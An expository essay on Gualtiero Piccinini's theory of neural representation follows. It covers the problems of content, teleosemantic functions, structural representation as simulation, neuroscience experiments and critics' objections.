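# Gualtiero Piccinini on neural representation and the problem of content

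## The six problems of content and the ideas behind Piccinini's answer

A neural representation is a state of a nervous system that stands for something, usually outside the nervous system, and helps the animal deal with that thing. Neuroscientists say that cells in the hippocampus represent places and that activity in the visual cortex represents colours, and they explain perception, memory and movement by what the brain does with such states. Philosophers have long found this way of speaking puzzling, because it is not obvious how a burst of electrical activity, a physical event like any other, could be about a place or a colour.

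Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, works on the nature of computation and the foundations of neuroscience. He set out his account of neural representation in the book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (Oxford University Press, December 2020). In *Situated Neural Representations*, an article published in *Frontiers in Neurorobotics* in April 2022, Piccinini (2022) applies that account to six puzzles about meaning and argues that they have a single solution, based on how a living animal learns by acting.

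A representation's vehicle is distinct from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of neural firing. The semantic content is what that state is about, or how it represents its target, the thing or situation it is supposed to track. One vehicle can have different contents. Piccinini's example is the word "burro", which means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish. The letters are the same, so the difference in meaning must come from the people who use the word. Philosophers call content that depends on users in this way derivative. Original content is content that a state has without any interpreter.

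### The six problems

If a firing pattern also borrowed its content, an interpreter inside the head would have to supply it. The interpreter's own states would then need content from somewhere, and so on without end. So some states must have original content. The problem of the source of original content is how a physical state could acquire it, and theorists disagree about the answer.

The next problem is how vehicles are coordinated with their content. A computer that reasons about animals may infer "there is a barking animal" from "there is a dog", but it should not infer "there is a meowing animal". The programmer of an ordinary computer knows both the symbols and their meanings, and so can write rules that fit the meanings. The brain has no programmer, and a mechanism in the brain that did the same job would need separate access to the vehicles and to their contents in order to match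 them. Piccinini observes that this does not seem possible.

Another problem is the causal efficacy of content, or how content can affect behavior. Piccinini's dog Cinnamon licks his face because she is happy that he is home. Part of the explanation, supposedly, is a state in her brain with the content that he is home; a state with the content that the cat is meowing would not explain the licking. But nerves and muscles respond to the state's physical vehicle, which seems to leave nothing for the content to cause. Content also seems to be a relation between the vehicle and something else, and such a relation does not seem able to cause anything. If both points hold, content has no effect on behavior, and explanations that appeal to it are illusory.

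A famous example of the problem of determinacy comes from a 1959 paper on the frog's visual system by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues. Certain signals let a frog detect, catch and eat bugs. Philosophers have taken the content of these signals to be "fly", "something small, dark and moving" or "food". Even those who hold nearly the same theory of content have disagreed. Some conclude that the signals have no definite content and so are not representations.

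Distality concerns the long causal chain between a thing and the brain state it causes. Light from a flower activates the retina, the retina sends spikes along the optic nerve, and the spikes activate the thalamus. The flower and each of these steps correlate with the later brain state and help cause it. Why should that state represent the flower, and not the light or the activity in the retina?

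The last problem is misrepresentation. On a dark night, an animal may mistake a horse for a cow. Its brain state then has the content "cow", although a horse caused it. On a theory that determines a state's content by its cause, the content would be "horse", and the state would not count as a mistake.

Any theory of content that starts from causes or correlations needs some further ingredient that picks out one cause as the right one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses as a foil a crude theory that lacks this ingredient and that nobody has ever held, on which a representation's content is whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both produce the same visual state. On the crude theory, the state means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", so it is correct even when the wall is white. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

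A more drastic response is to give up the idea that brain states really have content. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, review two versions. Interpretivists such as Daniel Dennett hold that content belongs to a useful description of a system and that rival descriptions can be equally good. Eliminativists hold that scientists who speak of "representations of X" are only classifying internal states by their role in dealing with X. Either view makes the six problems much less pressing. Morgan and Piccinini object that both views leave unclear why ascribing content to brain states that have none is so useful. Piccinini is a realist about content, so he has to answer the problems directly.

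In his 2022 article, Piccinini leaves out phenomenal consciousness, which is what experience is like for the one who has it. He also takes no side on extended cognition, the thesis that some mental states or processes occur outside the skull, and offers no full theory of propositional thought, the kind of thought that a sentence can express and that is strictly true or false. He leaves it to a separate project to explain how a belief can concern something that does not exist, or how a person can believe something of the morning star without believing it of the evening star, though they are the same planet. His subject is a more basic kind of representation, which he thinks makes up most of the mental life of most animals and which he judges by degrees of accuracy instead of truth and falsehood. This restriction matters for the frog example, because perhaps only linguistic thought could meet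 the demand for one exact, sentence-like content.

### Information and function

Piccinini builds on informational teleosemantics, which he considers the most successful account of content so far and associates with Fred Dretske, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea. On this theory, a state's content is roughly the information it has the function of carrying.

Information here is close to what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, as in "smoke means fire". Natural meaning is everywhere, including in the rings of a tree, which carry information about its age although nothing in the tree reads them. Natural meaning also cannot be mistaken in the way that a belief can. The appeal to function is an attempt to deal with both difficulties. Tree rings do not have the function of carrying information, so they do not count as representations. A heart that does not pump blood is defective because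 pumping blood is its function. Similarly, a state with the function of carrying information about cows is in error if it occurs when there is no cow.

Piccinini uses a weak notion of carrying information. A state S carries information about a target T if the occurrence of S raises the probability that T is present, that is, if P(T | S) > P(T). Suppose that a fly is within a frog's reach 1% of the time, and that the chance rises to 60% when a certain signal fires. The signal then carries information about flies, even though 40% of its firings are false alarms. A definition that required certainty would not count this signal as carrying information about flies.

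Because this notion of information is so weak, a single state carries information about many things. Activity in the visual cortex raises the probability that a flower is present, but also the probability of a certain pattern of light and of certain activity in the retina. Probability alone therefore cannot settle the distality problem or the question of what the frog's signal means, so the theory needs function to select among the candidates.

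*Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini 2018) makes the theory more exact and adds a condition about use. It says that a state S in an animal's representational system R represents that P if a function of R is to produce S in such a way that S carries the information that P and can guide the animal's behaviour with respect to P. If S represents that P but P is false, S misrepresents. Motor commands need a different clause because their function is to change the world. S commands that P if a function of R is to produce S so that S brings P about. An unfulfilled command is a failure of execution, whereas a sensory state that doesn't match the world is a failure of tracking. The 2022 article deals mainly with states whose function is to fit the world.

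Piccinini thinks existing versions of this theory at least partly solve four of the six problems: original content, determinacy, distality and misrepresentation. They can do so because a state has the function of tracking something in the animal's surroundings, and no interpreter has to assign that function. He considers coordination and, above all, causal efficacy harder. A theory can specify which information a state has the function of carrying without explaining how the brain's operations came to suit that information, or how the content affects what the muscles do.

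Piccinini is not fully satisfied with the standard treatment of misrepresentation either. A response to a horse counts as an error only if some fact gives the state the function of tracking cows rather than cows-or-horses-in-the-dark. Neander looks for this fact in evolution, and Dretske looks for it in a period of learning, after which the function is fixed. Piccinini objects to Dretske that nobody has found a principled way to mark the end of that period, and that in general nervous systems never stop learning. His objection to the appeal to evolution is broader and concerns what a function is.

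### Functions as contributions to goals

Two accounts of biological function have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s. On the causal-role account, any part that a trait plays in the workings of a complex system is a function. On the selected-effects account, which Neander accepts, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. For example, hearts have the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts that pumped well were passed on. Piccinini rejects both as accounts of the basic notion of function. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, a blog post that sets out the alternative, Dong and Piccinini point out that neurons produce heat as well as electrical signals, and that the causal-role account cannot treat the signals as the function and the heat as a by-product. The selected-effects account has trouble with new traits. A mutation that lets a bacterium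 digest a new sugar immediately helps it survive, yet on that account the trait has no function until selection has acted on it.

Piccinini proposes that a function is a stable contribution to an organism's goals. He recognises four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A goal in this sense does not require a mind. These four count as goals because they take work, and because a population whose members all failed at them would eventually die out. The contribution has to be regular. Dong and Piccinini imagine a person whose headache sends them out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache saves the person's life, but this is not a function of headaches because they do not regularly save people from bombs.

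Malfunction is harder to fit into an account of this kind, because a failing heart contributes little or nothing. Piccinini answers by looking at the heart's type. Because some hearts can pump blood, pumping is the function of all hearts, including those that can't pump or can't pump fast enough when the body needs it. Whether an organ is malfunctioning also depends on the circumstances. Digestion slows during hard exercise because the muscles need the blood, and Dong and Piccinini consider this a sensible trade-off between functions, not a malfunction.

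Defenders of selected effects have challenged this point. In *Selection is Inescapable*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi reply to the blog post that selection is indispensable. They imagine a pandemic of pneumonia in which most lungs stop supplying the blood with oxygen. If function is regular contribution, those lungs would seem to have lost their function just when everybody would call them diseased. Dong and Piccinini answer in *Rethinking Functions* that a trait's function is what it does when it contributes to the organism's goals. If those lungs did help anyone survive, it would be by supplying oxygen. They also suggest that a contribution is regular enough if natural selection could act on it. This reverses the order of explanation in the selected-effects account, since an effect can be selected because it is a function.

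Fabian Hundertmark put a dilemma to them in the discussion under the post. If no actual trait of the type needs to perform the function, a womb might have the function of releasing eggs, since it would be useful if wombs did so. If some must perform it, the pandemic problem returns. Piccinini's 2022 wording takes the second option, since it requires that some members of the type be able to perform the function. This is enough for a pandemic that spares some lungs, but a disease that robbed every lung of its capacity would still be awkward for him. Selected effects theories handle that case easily. The dispute matters for content because every teleosemantic theory treats error in representation as a failure of function, and so needs an account of when a trait is failing to explain when a brain state is wrong.

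Piccinini gives a further reason to avoid selection in one sentence of a footnote, where he says that his account of function allows content to be causally efficacious. His reasoning is probably that if a state's function consists in what happened to its ancestors, then its content consists partly in past events that are not at work in the animal now. A contribution to present goals, by contrast, depends on what the state can do in the living animal.

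### Computation without meaning

Most neuroscientists and many philosophers accept that the brain computes. If computing were by definition the handling of meaningful symbols, that would be enough to show that the brain has meaningful states. Jerry Fodor summed up this semantic view of computation in the slogan "no computation without representation". Shagrir defends a version of it in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. On his version, laptops and nervous systems compute partly because they have semantic properties, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks have none and do not compute.

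Piccinini has opposed the semantic view for about two decades. In *Computing Mechanisms* (2007), he separates the question of whether and what a system computes from the question of what, if anything, it represents. Accordingly, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computation in Physical Systems*, he defines computation as the processing of vehicles according to rules that are sensitive to differences between portions of the vehicles, by a mechanism that has the function of doing so. The rules do not depend on any particular material, so gears or transistors could carry out the same computation. Rocks do not compute because they have no functions. A stomach has functions, but it does not compute because its work depends on the particular chemistry of food. None of these distinctions depends on meaning. In favour of the definition, Piccinini notes that the mathematical theory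 of computation does not seem to presuppose representation, and that defenders of the semantic view have not agreed on which ways of handling representations count as computing.

Piccinini therefore cannot take this shortcut. If the rules of a computation can be stated without mentioning meaning, then a brain's following them does not show that its states are about anything, or that the rules suit what those states are about. He does believe that neural computations typically operate on representations, as *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* makes clear. But that is a claim about brains, and it needs its own evidence and its own account of what makes a neural state a representation.

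## What makes a brain state a representation

Piccinini thinks neural representations work like street maps. A map's lines are arranged roughly as the streets are, and a traveller can use that arrangement to find the way. Piccinini calls neural representations "structural representations", meaning internal models that guide behaviour toward a target and whose parts are related to one another as the target's parts are.

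Piccinini defines a structural representation as a system that has the function of having four features: it is homomorphic to its target, signals from the target activate it, it can guide behaviour with respect to the target, and it can be decoupled, meaning it can still guide behaviour when the target is not currently sending signals.

Place cells in a rat's hippocampus can illustrate all four conditions. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Thomson and Piccinini leave the representation of space out of their 2018 paper, but Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, use place cells to illustrate a very similar list.

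A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves relations. Suppose that cells a, b and c fire when an animal is at the door, in the middle and at the food dish of a long box, respectively, and let f map each cell to its place. The mapping preserves relations if, whenever two cells stand in a relation R, their places stand in a corresponding relation S, so that R(a, b) implies S(f(a), f(b)). R might be "strongly connected to" and S "close to". Cells a and b can then be strongly connected, and so can b and c, but a and c cannot, because the door is far from the dish. Lee and Calder report that the firing rates of real place cells and the strength of their connections correspond to distances in the environment. The correspondence is partial, but it only has to be good enough for the task.

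The other three features concern how this map is activated and used. First, a cell fires when the rat reaches the right spot and senses what is there. Second, the rat uses the correspondence to find its way, so it would go wrong if the connections put the dish next to the door. Third, the rat can plan a route before setting out, when it can't yet sense the places along the way. Lee and Calder's list, taken from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, has no separate condition about activation by signals. It instead requires that the system can detect its own errors, as when a rat fails to find the food and revises its map.

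Homomorphism alone would make representations far too common. With a free choice of parts and relations, one can find a correspondence between almost any two things. Anyone can pair three pebbles with three cities so that the heavier pebble always goes with the larger city, but the pebbles do not represent the cities. Adding a causal connection is not enough either, since tree rings are causally connected to the years whose order they match but do not represent them. A thermometer that controls a heater comes closer. The height of its mercury corresponds to the temperature, responds to it and guides what the heater does. It fails the decoupling condition, because it can respond only to the temperature around it.

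A system could also have all four features by luck, so Piccinini requires that having them be one of its functions. On his account, this means that having them makes a stable contribution to the animal's goals. A representation can still fail to perform its function. If disease scrambles the connections in a rat's hippocampus, the rat's map may no longer fit the box. The map would still be a representation, though a bad one, because it belongs to a type that has the function of fitting.

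The philosopher Marco Facchin argued in 2021 that even this definition is too broad. As Piccinini summarises the argument, receptors, which merely respond to the presence of something, are not genuine representations, but some receptors are structural representations, so some structural representations are not genuine. Piccinini replies in a footnote that Facchin makes a plausible case only that some receptors are not genuine representations. Those may not be the receptors that meet the definition, so the conclusion does not follow. He adds that even if the conclusion were true, other structural representations could still be genuine, which is all he needs. He is right about the logic, but the added remark is a large concession, because if some things meet the definition without representing anything, the definition is missing a condition.

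### Representation as simulation

Piccinini adds conditions for nervous systems. A neural structural representation is a state of a simulation, meaning a system of states that is homomorphic to a target and can evolve roughly as the target does. A simulation changes with its target and can run ahead of it, unlike a printed map, which stays the same when the traffic moves. The state must also belong to a system whose functions are to build and maintain a simulation of the animal's body and environment, to use it to guide behaviour by issuing motor commands, and to update it by combining information from the body and environment with the system's own motor commands.

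A system that does these things has the four features. Its simulation is homomorphic to the target by definition. Incoming information activates the simulation, which guides behaviour through the motor commands. The simulation can also evolve on its own, so its states can be decoupled from the target. For example, a rat crossing the box in the dark could estimate its position from its last estimate and its own commands to walk, then correct the new estimate when its whiskers touch a wall.

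Neuroscientists have found mechanisms of this kind in some narrow domains. They call a mechanism that predicts the sensory effects of a motor command a forward model, and the copy of the command that it uses an efference copy. Thomson and Piccinini give the example of a person shaking a salt shaker, whose grip tightens in time with the changing load, too early to be a response to feeling the shaker slip. They also review experiments on animals. Weakly electric fish discharge electricity to create a field around themselves and find objects by how they distort it. The fish's brains cancel out the sensory effects of their own discharges. When experimenters added an artificial distortion after every discharge, the fish learned within minutes to cancel that too. In cats following a moving target, visually responsive cells in the cerebellum responded to the expected target even when the experimenters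 had switched it off.

These results show prediction, and the cats' cells also show decoupling. They do not show that an animal has a general simulation of its body and environment, which the 2022 definition requires. Thomson and Piccinini wrote in 2018 that it might take up to 20 years to get a much better idea of how far forward models extend.

### Representations in the laboratory

Thomson and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate neural representations, and that these are therefore as real as neurons. They reject the usual view among philosophers, which treats representations as unobserved things that a theory posits to explain behaviour.

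They turn their definitions of sensory and motor representation into criteria that experimenters can check. A sensory signal must carry information, guide behaviour, and belong to a systematic mapping in which similar signals correspond to similar external states. A motor signal must correlate with a future state of the body or environment, belong to a mapping of this kind, and cause the movements that bring that state about.

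Their main sensory case is area MT, a region of the visual cortex. Almost all neurons there respond to movement, many with a strong preference for one direction, and neurons with similar preferences lie close together. Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated single spots in the MT of monkeys that were judging the direction of a moving display. The monkeys' answers shifted toward the direction the stimulated neurons preferred. Newsome and Paré had earlier used a chemical to inactivate MT in monkeys, which became much worse at judging motion but did as well as before on other visual tasks. The recordings show that activity in MT carries information about motion and maps onto it, and the interventions show that the monkeys use these signals.

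A second group of experiments concerns memory over a short delay. A monkey looks at the centre of a screen while a cue flashes elsewhere. After a delay, usually 1 to 40 seconds, the monkey has to move its eyes to where the cue was. Most neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex keep firing during the delay, each for particular cue locations. This activity could be a memory of the cue or a plan for the coming eye movement. To separate the two, Funahashi and colleagues had monkeys look in the direction opposite to the cue on some trials. They found that 59% of the neurons kept track of the cue and 25% were tuned to the movement. Damage to the prefrontal cortex on one side made monkeys worse at looking toward remembered locations on the other side. They could still look at a cue that stayed visible, so the damage had not simply impaired their eye movements.

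In the motor case, Georgopoulos and colleagues trained monkeys to move a hand in eight directions. Individual neurons in the primary motor cortex fired most before movements in a particular direction. Other recordings show that activity in the hand area rises about 100 milliseconds before the hand moves. When Graziano and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex for about half a second at a time, monkeys made whole coordinated actions, such as bringing a hand to the mouth or reaching as if to grasp something.

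The experiments are strong evidence that these signals carry information and that animals use it. They fit less well with Piccinini's later definition, which requires decoupling. The 2018 criteria for sensory representations do not include decoupling, and the MT experiments do not test for it. The delay experiments do, since the neurons fire while the cue is gone. Thomson and Piccinini also cite a case from early vision. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina and there are no light receptors. In capuchin monkeys, the matching region of the visual cortex still contains an orderly map of that part of the scene, apparently because the brain fills it in from the surrounding scene.

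### Does observation escape theory?

The philosopher Zoe Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, accepts that a microelectrode may let a scientist observe a neuron's activity. But not all neural activity is representational, so the scientist has to infer whether a signal represents anything by checking the observed firing and behaviour against criteria like those above. These criteria are already a theory of what representations are.

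Drayson concludes that Thomson and Piccinini cannot get what they want from the word "observe". If observation excludes inference from theory, nobody has observed a neural representation. If it includes such inference, representations are still things we should believe in if the theory that posits them is good enough, which is what the old debate was already about.

Experimenters stimulate MT much as physicists spray electrons at things to change their charge. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that being able to do this gives physicists reason to believe in electrons, whatever they think of theories about them. Drayson agrees that the experimenters directly manipulate neurons and thereby change behaviour, but a sceptic can accept this too and still deny that the neurons have content.

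Thomson and Piccinini anticipate part of this objection. They note that experimenters often use theories to design experiments and interpret data, but say these theories often have support independent of the matter in dispute. For example, physiologists relied on Ohm's law to record the electrical signals of nerve cells, and the case for Ohm's law did not depend on any debate about those signals. This reply applies to electrodes and staining methods but not to the criteria for representation, because what makes a state a representation is itself in dispute.

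Electrical activity in a muscle precedes movement, varies systematically with it and causes it, so it seems to meet all three motor criteria. Thomson and Piccinini nevertheless deny that it represents movement. They say that muscles receive motor commands and that only the central, goal-directed command is representational. This distinction is reasonable, but it comes from their theory, and no recording from the muscle could reveal it.

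Drayson's objection weakens Piccinini's realism less than it weakens his claim that experiments should settle the debate. In April 2025 Piccinini confirmed to Drayson that he is a scientific realist, someone who believes that the things our best theories posit exist, whether or not anyone can observe them. He can therefore present the experiments as evidence for a theory of representation and still conclude that neural representations are real.

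### Looking for the map

Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, agrees that if the brain contains structural representations, neuroscientists should be able to find the physical states that carry them, but argues that they have found none. Facchin's test is Gładziejewski's list of conditions, with homomorphism replaced by a one-to-one mapping between some parts of the neural vehicle and some parts of the target.

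Single neurons fail this test because their responses have no suitable parts. A neuron may fire when a tilted bar appears, but no neuroscientist claims that the first spike represents the left end of the bar.

Maps made of many neurons look more promising. The sensory cortex, for example, contains a distorted map of the body, in which neighbouring areas mostly serve neighbouring body parts. Facchin objects that this layout does not guide behaviour, because a neuron's contribution depends on its inputs, outputs and connections. Moving neurons around while preserving all of these would not change what the animal does. Facchin also cites an experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues gave rats infrared sensors that fed into the sensory cortex. In some rats the sensors were connected in an order that followed the body map, and in others they were not. The second group learned more slowly but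 eventually did just as well.

Thomson and Piccinini cite the same study for nearly the opposite purpose. They point out that rats became disoriented when the experimenters scrambled the connections after the animals had learned to use the sensors. The two findings are compatible, because rats can learn to use many different arrangements but then depend on the one they have learned. This counts against treating the anatomical layout as the representation and fits an account like Piccinini's, in which learning determines how an animal uses its neural states.

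The objection about layout does not apply to place cells, because the relation that matters is which cells tend to activate which others. But Facchin also objects that the mapping is not one-to-one, because one cell corresponds to many things. Place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events, and MT neurons respond to the position, size, speed and depth of a stimulus as well as to its direction. Facchin allows that a map can contain a few such ambiguities, as if one dot stood for both Paris and Rome, but argues that they are the rule in the brain. In the motor cortex, sites that control more than one limb become more common during development, as control of movement improves.

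A natural reply is that the map consists of patterns across many cells. A cell that responds to both place and odour is ambiguous by itself, but the pattern across a thousand such cells may not be. Piccinini says in a comment under *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* that representations are usually distributed over many neurons. Facchin accepts that the set of all patterns a brain region can produce may be structurally similar to a set of targets. But the region can produce only one pattern at a time, so the patterns cannot be parts of a single vehicle the way dots are parts of a paper map.

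This last argument depends on taking a structural representation to be one object with all its parts present at once. In Piccinini's 2022 definition, the homomorphism instead holds between the target and a whole system of states, and each state is a representation because it belongs to that system. The hands of a clock can be in only one position at a time, yet the sequence of positions corresponds to the sequence of hours. Facchin recognises that some philosophers use the term in this way, but objects that a set of states is an abstraction and so cannot be a working part of a brain, and that membership in such a set does not settle what a state does. Piccinini could answer that the working part is the neural system that goes through the states, and that his three functions specify what the states do.

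Facchin's case is strong against the idea that brains contain something like a paper map, but weaker against the idea that they contain simulations. Piccinini still has to show that relations among whole patterns match relations in the world and that the animal exploits the match. Thomson and Piccinini rely largely on recordings from single neurons and stimulation of small areas, which can show that a signal matters to behaviour but are not well suited to showing such a match or its use. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe a proposal by two other critics, Burnston and Ryan, that talk of neural representation concerns latent structures governing the responses of the whole organism. If so, the responses of isolated neurons may be largely irrelevant.

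### Is there a consensus?

Piccinini writes that there is a "widespread consensus" that structural representation is the notion relevant to cognitive neuroscience. Thomson and Piccinini go further and say that experimental neuroscientists already agree that signals meeting their criteria are representations. As evidence, they note that researchers rarely describe individual light receptors as representing the visual world, but very often describe the cells that carry the eye's output to the brain this way.

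A survey by the philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery gives a less settled picture. *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences"* describes their four studies with neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Participants read about a fictional experiment on the perception of faces and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether various terms fitted the brain activity in it. On average, they neither accepted nor rejected "represents", and they were more willing to say that the activity responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them.

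Two of Favela and Machery's results are relevant to Piccinini's account. Participants were equally likely to call the brain activity a representation whether or not they were told it had a function, although function is central to Piccinini's definition. They were also reluctant to say that the brain misrepresented anything when a region associated with faces responded to a house. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept is unclear and that researchers confuse representations with natural signs, which cannot be wrong.

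The survey does not show that researchers reject representations. In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery say that neuroscientists and psychologists are both committed to the importance of representations in understanding the brain and mind. Participants may also have hesitated because they wanted to know more about what the region was doing before saying it had made a mistake, and Machery concedes that the data cannot rule this out. Piccinini's consensus is easier to find among philosophers. Facchin, who rejects the conclusion, describes Gładziejewski's account as the standard one, and Lee and Calder call the structural approach increasingly popular. Scientists seem to agree that representations matter, but they don't share a view of what counts as one.

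## How situated learning is meant to give neural states their content

Piccinini's definition describes what a neural representation does, but not how a pattern of firing comes to do it for one target rather than another. He thinks this happens mainly through learning, as an animal discovers the effects of its own actions, and that this kind of learning solves all six problems of content.

### Learning by acting

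Piccinini calls the process active learning. When a kitten reaches for a ball, for example, its brain sends a motor command to the paw, and its simulation uses a copy of the command to predict the sight of the paw moving forward and the feel of the ball. The brain then compares this prediction with the signals that arrive from the eyes and the paw. If the ball is farther away than the simulation had placed it, the paw misses, and the brain uses the mismatch to correct the simulation and improve its next command. This loop runs all the time and gives feedback almost at once.

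A nervous system can learn to represent its body as distinct from its environment because signals from the two depend differently on its commands. The paw moves whenever the command goes out, for example, whereas the ball moves only if the paw hits it. The nervous system can also learn from regularities in the environment, which mostly stays the same while the animal's viewpoint changes and changes in particular ways when the animal acts on it. Piccinini cites Hubel and Wiesel's work on kittens with one eye closed as evidence that abnormal visual stimulation during a critical period can irreversibly damage vision. That work shows a need for normal input, but not for feedback from the animal's own movements, which is the more distinctive part of his claim.

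Enaction is the continuous two-way influence between the nervous system and the world. Each command the brain sends changes the input it uses to test its next prediction. Affect, in Piccinini's basic sense, consists of internal signals that evaluate the state of the animal and its surroundings. Without affect, prediction errors could make the kitten's simulation more accurate, but they would not lead the kitten to choose actions that meet its needs.

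Piccinini says that animals need all four to acquire representations normally. He adds in a footnote that one of them may not contribute in some cases of atypical development or brain disease.

### Where original content comes from

According to Piccinini, neural states get their original content from active learning together with evolution, which shapes how the nervous system develops. A kitten's brain, for example, comes to have states that track balls and guide its paw toward them, and he holds that a state with those functions already has content.

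Piccinini's appeal to evolution seems to conflict with his later claim that evolution is a "nonstarter" as the source of representational functions. Both statements could be true if evolution helped to produce the states, but their functions consist in what states of that type now contribute to animals' goals, though he does not say this explicitly.

In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto raise a more basic doubt about Piccinini's earlier work, questioning whether tracking and guidance are enough for content. The height of the tide corresponds to the position of the Moon, but the tide does not represent the Moon. Piccinini can agree, because the tide, like the rings of a tree, has no function of tracking anything. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that function explains why a frog's behaviour targets some things and not others, but not whether the frog's visual system represents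 them as food, as flies or as black dots. If content requires representing things under a description in this way, active learning has not been shown to produce it. Piccinini thinks a basic representation can be more or less accurate about its target without describing it as a sentence would.

Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget argued that philosophers had made little progress in explaining intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things. In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023), Piccinini disagreed, saying that his 2022 article accounts for original content and causal efficacy, among other things. He saw no separate need to show that his proposed basis is sufficient for intentionality, since whatever explains it must be sufficient. In the comments, Mendelovici agreed that an explanation must be sufficient, but replied that he first has to show that he has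 explained the phenomenon people notice in their own thoughts and experiences, and not some other feature of unconscious states. The 2022 article cannot show this because it sets consciousness aside.

### How operations come to fit meanings

Piccinini argues that the brain doesn't need a programmer because a single learning process shapes both its representations and the operations performed on them. An animal learning about dogs, for example, learns to activate a certain state when a dog is near, and learns what to expect and do when that state is active. If the state led it to expect meowing, the dog's barking would produce an error, and the brain would adjust the connection. The brain therefore never has to match an existing set of contents to an existing set of operations.

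This removes the need for an inner programmer, but Piccinini goes further and says that the common origin guarantees the match. Yet learning can go wrong, for example when an animal bitten once comes to expect a bite from every dog. Piccinini also holds that the operations performed on a representation help give it its content. If every operation did so, an animal could never process a representation in a way that did not suit its content, because the content would change to fit. He needs to distinguish the operations that fix what a state is about from those that are mistakes. His notion of function might let him do so, but he does not draw the distinction.

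Innate representations are a harder case because the animal has not learned them. Piccinini says that if they exist, evolution and development must have built them through processes similar enough to active learning for them to work as representations. He does not describe these processes.

### Can content cause anything?

To explain how content can have effects, Piccinini appeals to a view of causal powers on which a power depends partly on the thing that has it and partly on what that thing is related to. A neuron, for example, can send a signal only if something can receive it. So content can be relational and still be a power. One property can also be both the exercise of a power and a power itself. A truck's momentum results from its power to set itself in motion, and it is also a power to move whatever the truck hits.

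Piccinini thinks a neural state's content is one of its causal powers. Suppose an animal has learned to activate a state of type R to track dogs, and R is now active. Its content is roughly "dog there now and will likely evolve in such and such a way". This content results from the nervous system's power to track dogs, and it is also a power to guide the animal's behaviour toward the dog. On this view, the physical state and its content therefore do not compete to cause the behaviour.

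One objection comes from the theory of mechanistic explanation, which explains a capacity by the parts and activities of the mechanism responsible for it. On this theory, whatever explains the capacity must lie within the mechanism. But if the content of a structural representation depends on its resemblance to something in the environment, content is a relation that extends outside the mechanism. The difficulty is clearest when an animal plans a route to a place it cannot sense, or when its internal map does not resemble the place at all. The objection threatens representations of things in the environment, such as dogs and flowers. It does not apply when one part of the brain simulates another part of the brain or body, as in forward models of movement, because both the simulation and what it simulates are inside the animal.

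Piccinini can reply that content is a power that a state inside the animal gains through learning, and that resemblance only helps to explain why the power is useful. Content would then be local enough to cause behaviour. But the power would guide the muscles the same way whether or not a dog was there, so the connection with dogs must come from how the animal acquired the state and from the state's function. A critic can still object that these facts explain why the animal has the power but add nothing to what the power does.

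Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), also denies that content plays a causal role, but for a different reason. She accepts that the vehicles are real. In her view, a scientist explains a capacity such as vision by specifying the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the processes that compute it, and how the mechanism's states covary with things in the environment. She holds that this is enough to explain why the animal succeeds or fails. She calls the description of a state as representing an edge or a face a "gloss", which connects the mathematics to the capacity being explained and makes the flow of information easier to follow.

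Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content using a study of face recognition in macaques. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They modelled a cell's response as the dot product a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀, where the f's are the numbers describing the face and the a's are the cell's weights. Some cells' weights were mainly on shape and others' mainly on appearance. Heemskerk argues that both types compute the same function, and that Chang and Tsao could therefore distinguish them only by what they represent.

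Egan could answer that different weights define different functions, or that the difference is among the facts about covariation. Heemskerk replies to the first point that no mathematical principle determines the weights. They reflect how the cell responds to features of real faces, and nobody could explain what the cell contributes to recognising a face without mentioning those features. To the second, Heemskerk replies that too many things covary. Faces covary with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising a face. Heemskerk therefore limits content to what later areas of the brain can decode from the cells. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could reconstruct faces from the activity of about 200 cells, but Heemskerk concedes that whether the brain extracts the same information needs further testing.

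Heemskerk counts Piccinini as an ally but thinks his requirement that a state guide behaviour is too loose. The presence of flies may make a toad's snapping more successful even if its brain can decode only that little black dots are present. The face study gives good reason to think that neuroscientists have to mention what cells respond to. It offers less support for a content like "dog", because limiting content to what can be decoded may favour simple visible features over the objects that have them.

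### Flies, food and jade

Piccinini holds that the content of a basic representation has to be only as determinate as the animal's behaviour requires. Neuroscientists can discover that content by finding what a group of neurons responds to most under good sensory conditions. If several descriptions fit the result, any of them will do as long as they all pick out the same things in the animal's habitat.

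Piccinini supports this with the case of jade. Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite, and before modern chemistry nobody knew there were two. The word "jade" covered both, rather than meaning jadeite in one place and nephrite in another. In the same way, he says, if an animal cannot tell two substances apart and uses one state to track both, the state represents both. Philosophers who follow Hilary Putnam hold instead that two identical animals in different environments can have states with different contents, even when neither animal could detect the difference between the environments.

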